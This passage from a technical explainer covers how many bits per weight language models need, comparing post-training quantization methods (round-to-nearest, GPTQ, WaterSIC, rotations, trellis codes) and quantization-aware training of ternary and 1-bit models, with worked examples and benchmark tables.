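The damage falls at roughly the rate the formula predicts for the error. Llama-3-8B's cross-entropy rises by 2.9 bits per token at 1 bit per weight, 0.54 at 2 bits, 0.12 at 3 and 0.03 at 4, so each additional bit per weight divides the increase by between 4 and 5.5. The effect on test scores is similar. Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, scores 73 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After compression with WaterSIC, it scores 72.8 percent at 4.125 bits per weight, 70.5 at 3.125 and 61 at 2.125.

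GPTQ does clearly worse in these experiments, even with the same lossless coding. At 1.91 bits it gives Llama-3-8B a perplexity of 22.79, and it needs almost 4 bits to reach 6.74, which WaterSIC roughly matches with 3. This difference of about one bit overstates the benefit of unequal grids, because WaterSIC's other corrections also contribute to it.

Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, who also co-wrote WaterSIC, found a much smaller gap when they isolated the effect of the grids. They used the correlations between inputs in each layer of Llama-3-8B to calculate how much unequal grids would save at high bit rates. GPTQ comes within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC if the inputs are first rotated at random. Rotation helps because GPTQ does worst when the inputs are uncorrelated but very unequal in size. Mixing the inputs at random makes them more similar in size and easier to predict from one another, which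 GPTQ can use.

The gap can be arbitrarily large in theory, but it nearly vanishes for the one model Ordentlich and Polyanskiy examined. Nobody has yet worked out how large it can get after a random rotation, and the calculation assumes Gaussian weights and many bits per weight. Below about 2 bits, they expect other effects to dominate, and they point to WaterSIC's large measured advantage there.

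### Information content as a curve

The number of bits needed to describe a weight depends on the permitted error, and the formula shows that it grows without limit as that error approaches zero. The lossless figure of 10.5 bits is finite only because BF16 has already rounded the weights. An ideal code would match BF16's average squared rounding error on Gaussian weights with about 9.2 bits. Most of the other 1.3 bits or so record small weights more precisely than that average requires.

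*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) proves a related result for Gaussian weights and layer-output error. In principle, a sender can transmit the best possible 2-bit copy and later upgrade it to the best possible 4-bit copy with just 2 more bits per weight. We can therefore picture the weights as a stream of bits in order of importance, in which each additional bit per weight removes three quarters of the remaining error. The stream has no natural end, so any single figure for its length depends on how much error we choose to accept.

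The number of bits needed per weight depends heavily on how much error is allowed. For Llama-3-8B, storing each weight in 4 bits raises perplexity by 2 percent, 3 bits by 8 percent, and 2 bits by 45 percent. By this measure, a weight holds about 4 bits if the copy must be nearly perfect, and perhaps 2 or 3 if the model only has to be usable.

The number of bits needed to stay within a set error also varies between models. Llama-2-7B is about the same size as Llama-3-8B, but storing its weights at 2 bits each raises its perplexity by only 20 percent. Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, so its weights may contain less information to lose. Two models are too few to be conclusive, and these two differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the bits needed at a fixed tolerance depend partly on how much a model has learned, unlike the lossless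 figure.

The number of bits a weight needs also depends on what we want the network to remain good at. Lifar and colleagues used WaterSIC to compress Llama-3.2-1B to 2 bits per weight. When they calibrated on Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by two thirds on Wikipedia, to 16.19, and nearly tripled on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, from 12.77 to 37.73. When they calibrated on RedPajama, a broader mixture of text, perplexity was lower on C4, at 30.33, but higher on Wikipedia, at 27.43.

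### What the Gaussian limit leaves out

The formula treats the weights as independent Gaussian noise. If we ignore any dependence between them, their values do look Gaussian. Lifar and colleagues compared the weights of Llama-2-7B with a fitted Gaussian and found that the cumulative distributions differed by at most 1 percent for most types of matrix. The exceptions were the query and key matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. These contain somewhat more extreme values. Babaoglu and colleagues also found tails heavier than a Gaussian's.

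For a given variance, the Gaussian is the hardest distribution to compress, so these departures can only lower the number of bits. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fits some of the key matrices slightly better. If all the weights followed it, the saving at high bit rates would be only about 0.1 bit per weight.

The more important assumption is that the weights are independent. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy point out that weights start out as independent Gaussian noise and that their statistics remain largely similar after training. For a fixed Σ, the formula gives the same number of bits for a trained matrix as for a random one of the same size. But the random matrix would be useless in the network, so what the network has learned must lie in how its weights relate to one another and to the inputs. A code that exploited those relations might need far fewer bits.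 The Gaussian limit is a strict minimum only for noise. For a trained network, it is roughly the number of bits that are enough when the code ignores any pattern among the weights.

Measuring the error layer by layer is a further simplification. It gives every output of a layer equal importance, although some affect the model's predictions much more than others. Lifar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. In one experiment, they kept the rounded integers fixed and adjusted only the scale of each row and column to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's, which adds almost nothing to the file size. At 1 bit per weight, this cut the perplexity of Llama-3-8B on WikiText-2 from 47.15 to 18.97, and at 2 bits from 8.93 to 8.06. They made the adjustments on Wikipedia text, which inflates the gain on this test, but a gain of that size still means that the copy with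 the least error in each layer can be far from the best copy of the whole model.

The error measures how far the copy is from one particular set of weights, but very different weights may compute the same function. The known exact equivalences save few bits. Reordering the hidden units saves 0.001 bit per weight. In Llama-3-8B, we can also rotate the vector of 4,096 numbers that passes from layer to layer if we adjust the weights on either side to match. This rotation has about 8.4 million free numbers, only 0.1 percent of the model's parameter count.

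Approximate equivalences could save many more bits. Two networks trained from different random seeds have similar abilities but would count as very poor copies of each other by the layer-output measure. Some networks that perform as well as the trained one may take far fewer bits to write down. A method that only rounds the original weights will not find these networks, because it stays close to those weights.

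## Rounding trained language models to four bits and below

Post-training quantization replaces each 16-bit weight in a finished model with one of a small set of values, so the file only has to record which value each weight gets. Engineers have proposed hundreds of ways to do this, and their tests show how many bits per weight are enough for a model to keep a particular ability.

### Round-to-nearest

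The simplest method lays an evenly spaced grid over the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid value. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 Bits*, give the formulas for b bits:

scale s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

zero-point z = round(−min / s)

code q = round(x / s) + z, limited to the range from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1

restored weight = s × (q − z)

The scale is the distance between neighbouring grid values, and the zero-point is the code that stands for a weight of zero. For a row of six weights ranging from −0.30 to 0.45, the 4-bit scale is 0.75/15 = 0.05 and the zero-point is 6. With 2 bits, the scale is 0.75/3 = 0.25 and the zero-point is 1.

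| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit code | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Restored from 4 bits | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2-bit code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Restored from 2 bits | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

At 4 bits, no weight moves by more than 0.02. At 2 bits, the four middle weights become zero, and the total squared error is 34 times as large as at 4 bits.

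Much of the error at 2 bits comes from a single outlier, the 0.45, which stretches the grid. Without it, the scale would shrink to 0.137, and the squared error on the other five weights would fall from 0.0315 to 0.0042. Common formats therefore give each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (von Berg, Datres and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models and found that the choice of rule for setting the scale changed perplexity substantially at 2 to 3 bits and negligibly from 6 bits upwards.

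Round-to-nearest performs badly at 2 bits even when each group of weights has its own scale. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *FidelityQ* that it raises the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to 432.

### Error compensation and rotation

GPTQ, the column-by-column method that WaterSIC builds on, is designed to preserve a layer's outputs rather than its weights. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

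1. Run sample text through the model and record how the layer's inputs vary together.
2. Round all the weights that multiply the first input.
3. Shift the weights that are still unrounded so that they cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
4. Move on to the next input and repeat until every weight is on the grid.

Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, both weights are 0.15, and weights are rounded to multiples of 0.25. Round-to-nearest moves both weights up to 0.25. The two errors reinforce each other, and the average squared output error is 0.036. GPTQ also rounds the first weight up to 0.25, but then lowers the second by 0.8 × 0.10, to 0.07, which rounds to 0. The average squared error is then 0.0085, less than a quarter as large, even though the second weight ends up further from its original value.

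Rotating a row of weights spreads any outlier over the whole row. The layer's output doesn't change if the matching rotation is applied to the inputs. For example, one rotation turns the row (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.9) into (0.5, −0.3, −0.5, 0.5). The sum of squares is still 0.84, but the largest entry has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, so a grid with the same number of points can be much finer.

To avoid storing a full rotation matrix, engineers flip the signs of the inputs at random and then apply a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions called a Hadamard transform, so the file needs only one sign per input. Fristrup, Pandey and Kariryaa explain in *ApexQuant* (2026) that a uniformly random rotation gives each weight in a long row a nearly Gaussian distribution, whatever the row looked like before. The Hadamard version comes close to this on real weights. Sukthanker and colleagues found that it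 lowered the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, from 5.7 to 3.0 in the matrices they sampled from Llama-3.1-8B. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.0.

Even after rotation, the rounding error depends on where the grid values are placed. Ordinary 2-bit rounding in groups of 128 weights left a squared error of 25 percent of the rotated weights' variance, which an ideal code could match with one bit per weight. Using the best four grid values reduced the error to 11.8 percent.

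### Vector and trellis codes

A vector code rounds several weights at once. It replaces each block of, say, eight weights with the index of the closest entry in a codebook, a list of typical blocks stored in the file. At 2 bits per weight, an index for eight weights has 16 bits and can point to any of 65,536 entries. Sukthanker and colleagues found that longer blocks reduced the error on the rotated Llama weights, from 10.9 percent for pairs to 9.8 percent for blocks of four and 8.0 percent for blocks of eight, against a theoretical limit of 6.25 percent.

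Longer blocks would need impractically large codebooks, which trellis codes avoid. The file holds a stream of bits, two for each weight, but each weight's value depends on the last several bits of the stream. If it depends on the last four, then in the stream 01 10 11 the second weight's value comes from 0110 and the third's from 1011. Each weight can take 16 values instead of four, but neighbouring weights share bits, so the encoder can't choose their values independently. Instead, it searches for the stream that best fits the whole sequence. Fristrup and colleagues used 14 bits of the stream for each value and sequences of 256 weights. This left an error of 7.2 percent on Gaussian-like weights, equivalent to wasting about 0.1 bit per weight.

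### Counting scales, codebooks and embeddings

A "2-bit" model takes more than 2 bits per weight. One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight, and a 16-bit zero-point would add another 0.125. The codebook of 65,536 blocks, each containing eight 16-bit values, takes up 65,536 × 8 × 16 ≈ 8.4 million bits, and the method VPTQ stores one for each matrix of an ordinary model. In Llama-3.1-8B, these codebooks add 0.27 bits per weight, for a total of 2.27.

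Some parts of the model usually stay at 16 bits. Sukthanker and colleagues didn't round the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, or the output layer, and they left these parts out of their 2-bit figures. They list total file sizes for the models they compressed with YAQA, a trellis method. Dividing these sizes by the number of parameters gives 4.8 bits per parameter for Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters and a large vocabulary, 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.4 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B.

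Labels on public model files are similarly imprecise. Sukthanker and Cameron found that one widely used set of "2-bit" files for Qwen3-1.7B stores between 2.8 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

### From four bits to two

Sukthanker and colleagues compared these methods on the same models in October 2026. Their question-answering score averages seven tests, including MMLU, in which the model mostly ranks given answers. Their generation score averages GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, both of which require the model to write out a solution. The table gives the best score at each precision before any further training.

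| Model | Test | 16 bits | 4 bits, one weight at a time | 2 bits, one weight at a time | 2 bits, trellis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Questions | 71.0 | 69.3 | 29.3 | 63.3 |
| | Generation | 73.2 | 65.8 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 73.1 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 65.1 |
| | Generation | 42.9 | 38.0 | 0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Questions | 72.6 | 70.3 | 29.4 | 66.0 |
| | Generation | 61.8 | 66.2 | 0 | 61.8 |

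Rounding to four bits lowers the models' question-answering scores by only 1.3 to 2.3 points, but Phi-4-mini and Llama lose about a tenth of their generation scores. Qwen's apparent gain is probably noise.

The two methods in the "one weight at a time" columns, QuaRot and SpinQuant, both combine a rotation with GPTQ. At 2 bits they fall to about 29 percent on question answering, the level of random guessing, and solve no generation tasks. YAQA uses about 2.3 bits and keeps roughly 90 percent of each model's question-answering score. The share of the generation score it keeps varies much more, from 51 percent for Phi-4-mini to 62 percent for Llama and 100 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen's mixture-of-experts design, which runs only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, can't fully explain this result, because OLMoE has the same type of design and keeps only about 64 percent.

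Recovery training can repair some of the damage. Sukthanker and colleagues froze the code of every weight and adjusted only the shared codebook values, training the model to match the original's next-token probabilities. Since the codes don't change, the file stays the same size. With their best recipes, question-answering scores rose to between 63 and 68 percent, compared with 71 to 73 percent at full precision. Scores on generation tasks sometimes rose more. One version of Phi-4-mini went from 54.1 to 62.5 on GSM8K and from 20.7 to 36.6 on HumanEval, bringing its average to about 68 percent of the original's.

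Sukthanker and colleagues conclude that the collapse at 2 bits comes mainly from the way these methods represent weights, but particular rounding procedures seem to be at fault, because better ones can round one weight at a time and still work at 2 bits. Sukthanker and colleagues also tested EfficientQAT, which trains the model as it rounds. It scored 57.3, 62.4 and 69.0 on question answering for the three models, and the last score beats YAQA's. Chen and colleagues rotated the weights of Llama-2-7B, fitted four values to each row and then tuned only those values. They reached a perplexity of 6.62, compared with 6.66 for a well-known lattice method.

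As with WaterSIC, the calibration text influences what a 2-bit model stays good at. When Sukthanker and colleagues calibrated Phi-4-mini on worked reasoning instead of ordinary web pages, its generation score rose from 12.2 to 37.4 with the same number of bits, but its question-answering score fell from 63.3 to 58.5.

A further experiment suggests that a rounded model's weights can retain abilities that its test scores don't show. On harder problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 2-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.5, compared with 72.1 for the original. The 2-bit model often got stuck repeating itself. When Sukthanker and colleagues penalized repetition during generation, which changes no weights, its score rose to 63.4. The same penalty raised the original's score to 77.1, so the gap shrank from 31.6 points to 13.7, and more than half of the apparent loss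 was therefore not due to missing mathematical knowledge.

### How the answer depends on the test

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 compressed models and measured how much of the original model's score above chance each one kept. Llama-3-8B, rounded to 3 bits with GPTQ, kept 85 percent on common-sense questions but only 58 percent on knowledge questions and 60 percent on reasoning questions. The rounding method mattered at least as much as the type of question. Averaged over the three types, the same model kept 39 percent with round-to-nearest, 68 percent with GPTQ and 89 percent with SpQR, although SpQR stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision and so uses somewhat more than 3 bits.

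*Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) applied six rounding methods to two 7-billion-parameter code models and ran the programs the models wrote. At 4 bits, the models wrote correct programs nearly as often as before rounding. AQLM, which uses codebooks, matched or beat the unrounded models, while the lattice method QuIP# did worst, particularly on complicated prompts. Afrin and colleagues report that earlier experiments found notable losses at 2 to 3 bits.

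Rounding harms long chains of reasoning more, presumably because one wrong step can spoil the steps after it. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compared models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families at 3 and 4 bits. Scores on general tests usually changed little, but scores on AIME25, a set of hard competition math problems, fell much more. Qwen3-4B's AIME25 score dropped a lot even at 4 bits.

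Rounding also makes models write longer reasoning. In one test in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a model rounded to 3 bits with GPTQ wrote 32 percent more reasoning than the original. At 2 bits, *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found more loops and more answers that hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion.

Researchers who only test question answering can miss such losses. Sukthanker and Cameron built a five-stage method for compressing Qwen3-1.7B to about 2 bits, then left out stages to see what each contributed. The average score on seven question-answering tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but on MATH-500 the full method scored 43.0 and the reduced versions scored between 28.4 and 37.0.

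A compressed model can get the same score as the original while answering many questions differently. If it gets 50 questions right that the original got wrong, and 50 wrong that the original got right, the score is unchanged although 100 answers have switched. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) counts the switches in each direction separately. KL divergence from the original's next-token probabilities also picks up such changes, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that it tracks how much two models disagree, not which one is right.

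In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) let the number of bits per weight vary from layer to layer and searched for the smallest average that met each standard. Their looser standard requires the copy to keep an average of at least 99 percent of the original's benchmark scores. The stricter one requires an average overlap of about 0.99 between the two models' next-token probabilities. The overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each token. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. This is the highest rate at which the two models could pick the same token if we coordinated their random choices.

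| Model | Bits to keep benchmark scores | Bits to keep next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

The figures for Qwen3.5-27B are too low for the model as a whole, because they leave out layers that stayed at 16 bits.

Preserving a model's output probabilities takes 1 to 3 more bits per weight than preserving its benchmark scores. A 4-bit trellis version of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9 percent of the original's benchmark performance, but the overlap between the two models' output probabilities was only 0.954, so the 4-bit version would choose a different token at least once in every 22.

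The stricter standard probably counts some detail that makes no practical difference. When Helcig and colleagues ran the original Qwen3-8B's answers through the 5.70-bit version, the two models ranked different tokens first at 1.9 percent of positions, and the differences were minor, such as synonyms and punctuation. Benchmark scores have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure losses in anything outside the test.

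### Two-bit lookup tables

Some recent models keep many of their parameters in huge lookup tables. For each short run of tokens, the model fetches a few stored vectors and feeds them into its ordinary layers. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, compressed only these tables in three models, using a trellis code and one scale per vector. They also tried making every lookup return zeros, to remove the tables' contribution.

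| Model | Test | Original table | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | No table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | PopQA | 44.2 | 43.7 | 42.3 | 20.9 |
| | GSM8K | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 95.8 |
| | Overall | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | PopQA | 36.3 | 36.4 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| | Overall | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | PopQA | 26.6 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| | HumanEval | 68.9 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 9.1 |
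| | Overall | 68.2 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 30.5 |

Removing the tables provides a control that most quantization studies lack. If a score doesn't change after compression, the compressed part may have been irrelevant to the test. DeepSeek's table is nearly irrelevant to GSM8K, where removing it lowers the score by less than a point. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, removing the table lowers the score by 23.3 points, and the 2-bit version preserves 22.8 of those points. So about 2 bits per parameter are enough for almost everything the table contributes to this test.

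LongCat's drop in GSM8K score from 90.8 to 13.0 without its table is harder to interpret. The table is indexed by short runs of tokens, so it seems unlikely to contain most of the model's arithmetic. More probably, the other layers can't work properly without the vectors they usually receive.

Han and colleagues also looked for patterns that a better code could use. In one of DeepSeek's tables, 16 directions accounted for 19 percent of the variation among frequently used vectors, compared with 6 percent for random ones. Exploiting such patterns hardly helped. On Qwen's table, storing the average vector and four shared directions separately lowered the KL divergence from 0.0198 to 0.0188, but raised storage from 2.1 to 2.5 bits per parameter. Using the same extra bits in the ordinary trellis code would have lowered the divergence to about 0.0144. Trained weights can therefore have structure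 that takes more bits to describe than it saves, at least with simple methods like these.

### Larger models and longer training

Larger models usually tolerate coarser rounding. Zhou and colleagues rounded five Qwen3 models with GPTQ and measured what percentage of its original above-chance score each model kept.

| Bits | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
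|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

They found that rounding causes smaller errors within each layer of a larger model, and that these errors grow less as they pass through later layers. They also cite a comparison of two Llama-3.1 models rounded to 3 bits, in which average accuracy fell from 73.7 to 59.2 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model but only from 79.0 to 77.0 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model.

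Larger models lose their advantage at 2 bits in this table, probably because GPTQ fails for every model at that precision. With a different setup, *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* found mild damage at 2 bits for Qwen3-32B and much more for Qwen3-8B.

The pattern is also less clear under stricter standards. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model that Helcig and colleagues tested, needed the most bits to preserve its next-token probabilities. And fewer bits per parameter doesn't mean that a larger model contains less in total. Qwen3-14B at 3 bits takes up about 42 billion bits, compared with 16 billion for Qwen3-4B at 4 bits.

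The effect of longer training is more controversial. If training keeps adding information to the same number of weights, each weight should become harder to compress. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reported this pattern after rounding more than 1,500 checkpoints, snapshots of models during training. Longer training would also explain why Llama-3-8B degrades more than Llama-2-7B when rounded to 2 bits per weight.

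In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argue that such results mostly reflect the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding grew early on, stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall.

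To separate the two explanations, they trained models with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, from 12 to 100 billion tokens (roughly 75 to 625 tokens per parameter). Rounding damaged all the finished models by similar amounts. Averaging the weights of several related models also reduced the damage, sometimes to less than that of any individual model.

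These experiments weaken the case that Llama 3's weights are harder to compress because they contain more information, since the two generations of Llama may also differ in how their training ended. They don't rule out that explanation, because the models in the controlled experiment were tiny. The loss also falls quickly while the learning rate is coming down, so the network could be storing finer detail during that period. For now, sensitivity to rounding is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

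### Upper bounds without lower bounds

If a compressed model still shows a behaviour, its file size is an upper limit on the number of bits that behaviour requires, as long as the size includes scales, codebooks and any parts left at 16 bits. The limit applies only to the behaviour tested.

If a model fails when compressed to a given number of bits, that doesn't show it needs more, because a better method may succeed with the same number. For example, at about 2 bits per weight, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 432 with round-to-nearest, 6.62 with the method of Chen and colleagues and 6.57 with WaterSIC, compared with 5.47 for the original model.

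Methods are still improving. *ReQuant* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that another method has already rounded. It tries moving each of the model's codes a step or two along the grid and keeps any change that reduces the layer's output error. This improved the results of four methods without adding any bits. *D²Quant* (Yan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) raised the average score of Qwen3-8B at 2 bits to 57.2, from the previous best of 54.1 in its comparison, partly by adding a second set of scales that can be merged into an earlier layer.

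More training can lower the limit further. *Right On Q* (2026) trained 2-bit models on reasoning they generated themselves. Its 2-bit Qwen3-4B beat every competing 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size. Sukthanker and Cameron shrank a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 29.5 to 3.74 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter counting everything. The compressed model scored 94.8 on MATH-500, compared with 97.5 for the original.

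## Training networks with weights of one to four bits

Post-training quantization rounds weights that were learned without rounding. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so training can find weights that work well once rounded. Researchers have used it to train language models with one or two bits per weight, and these often outperform smaller 16-bit models that take up the same memory.

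### How quantization-aware training works

Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, which is impossible for a weight with only two possible values. Quantization-aware training therefore keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and repeats four steps.

1. Round the full-precision weights to the allowed values.
2. Run the network with the rounded weights and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each rounded weight.
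4. Apply that gradient to the full-precision copy.

The last step uses an approximation. Rounding is a step function, flat except at its jumps, so a tiny change in the full-precision weight almost never changes the rounded weight. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training would stop. The straight-through estimator instead treats rounding as a line with slope 1 during backpropagation, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

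Suppose a weight can only be 0.2 or −0.2, depending on the sign of its full-precision copy, which starts at 0.03. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first update lowers the copy to 0.01, and the network still uses 0.2. If the gradient stays the same, the second update lowers the copy to −0.01, and the weight changes to −0.2. The copy accumulates small updates until they are enough to change the weight. After training, only the rounded weights are needed.

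The estimator is least reliable for weights that lie far from any allowed value. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ignores the gradient of any weight whose rounding error exceeds half a grid step. It also applies a Hadamard transform before rounding, as many post-training methods do.

Rounding doesn't have to start at the beginning. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, cite earlier work that recommended ordinary training followed by rounding for the last 10 percent. They trained models with 86 million to 2.2 billion parameters and found that the best share grows with S, the number of training tokens per byte of rounded weights:

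best share = e^(−6.73 / ln S)

A model with a billion 4-bit weights takes up half a billion bytes. If it trains on 100 billion tokens, S is 200 tokens per byte and the best share is about 28 percent. With 1-bit weights, S is 800 and the best share is 37 percent. The formula's predictions are off by 9 percentage points on average. In the most extreme case for 1-bit models, training with a well-chosen share reached the same loss with about half the computation needed with a fixed share of 10 percent.

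### Ternary and one-bit models

BitNet (2023) was an early language model design with one-bit weights. Its successor, BitNet b1.58 (2024), allows each weight to be −1, 0 or 1. It is named for the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits needed to specify one of three values. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, a 2026 report, credits BitNet b1.58 with making ternary weights popular.

A common way to make weights ternary is to divide them by their average absolute size and round to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. The weights 0.30, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.50 have an average absolute size of 0.23. Dividing gives 1.30, −0.43, 0.09 and −2.17, which round to 1, 0, 0 and −1. The network multiplies these by the scale, 0.23, when it uses them. With one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, the total is 1.83 bits per weight.

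Newer ternary models include BitNet b1.58 2B4T and the 2026 model BitCPM-CANN, both of which *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) cites. A ternary model's file can be much larger than 1.58 bits per weight would imply. *TernaryLM* (2026) lists 132 megabytes for its 1.58-bit model and 528 megabytes for the 32-bit version. The smaller file is a quarter of the size, so it uses about 8 bits per weight.

The most informative comparison comes from *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026), which trained three models of about 7.7 gigabytes each on the same mixture of data. The two low-bit models used k-means, a method that chooses the allowed values to fit the weights instead of spacing them evenly.

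| Test | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

The 1-bit and 4-bit models both beat the 16-bit model on all twelve tests, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit model on nine. The 1-bit model actually averages 2.0 bits per parameter, and the 4-bit model averages 5.3. In the 1-bit model, each rounded weight takes 1.25 bits, including its share of the scales. The embeddings and output layer stay at 16 bits, so they take up about 40 percent of the memory despite holding only 5 percent of the parameters.

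The comparison also holds memory fixed but not training computation. All three models saw about 150 billion tokens, so the largest needed nearly eight times as much computation as the smallest. Some of its advantage would probably disappear if the 4-billion-parameter model trained on eight times as much text. This may not matter to someone who has to fit a model onto a particular device, but it considerably weakens the comparison as evidence about how much a parameter can learn.

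### Effective parameter count

To compare models with different precisions, researchers estimate an effective parameter count: the number of full-precision parameters that would give the same loss after training on the same data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and proposed the formula

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a constant fitted to the results. The first few bits add a lot and later ones add less and less. They then put N_eff into a standard formula for the loss:

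loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Maskey and colleagues fitted the same formula to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and found γ = 3.32 for the k-means method. We can use this value to work out what we can get from 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, of weights. This calculation ignores the embeddings and treats every weight alike.

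| Bits per weight | Parameters that fit | Multiplier | Effective parameters | Bits per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 billion | 0.99 | 4.0 billion | 16.1 |
| 8.25 | 7.8 billion | 0.92 | 7.1 billion | 9.0 |
| 4.25 | 15.1 billion | 0.72 | 10.9 billion | 5.9 |
| 2.25 | 28.4 billion | 0.49 | 14.0 billion | 4.6 |
| 1.25 | 51.2 billion | 0.31 | 16.1 billion | 4.0 |

At 1.25 bits, each weight is equivalent to only about a third of a full-precision parameter, but the same memory holds nearly 13 times as many. The last column is the most relevant to what a parameter is worth in bits. By this fit, low-precision weights totaling 4 bits can replace one 16-bit parameter.

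Under this formula, effective parameters per bit, (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, rise as P falls for every possible value of γ. A fit could therefore never put the best precision at 3 or 4 bits, so the three trained models are better evidence than the fitted curve.

Panferov and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a separate multiplier, eff(P), for each precision. They trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters and rounded both the weights and the activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next.

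| Bits per weight and activation | Multiplier, eff(P) | Bits per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

When both weights and activations are rounded, an effective parameter takes the fewest bits, 5.7, at 4-bit precision. One-bit training is stable but very inefficient, since it takes 50 one-bit parameters to match one ordinary parameter. Much of that inefficiency must come from rounding the activations, because when Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, 2 bits gave the lowest loss for a given model size, and 1 bit was competitive with 3.

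### Why estimates of the best precision differ

Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, Panferov and colleagues at about 4, and Maskey and colleagues at 1 or 2 for a model that has to fit into 8 gigabytes. The three papers largely answer different questions, so their findings about weights conflict less than they seem to.

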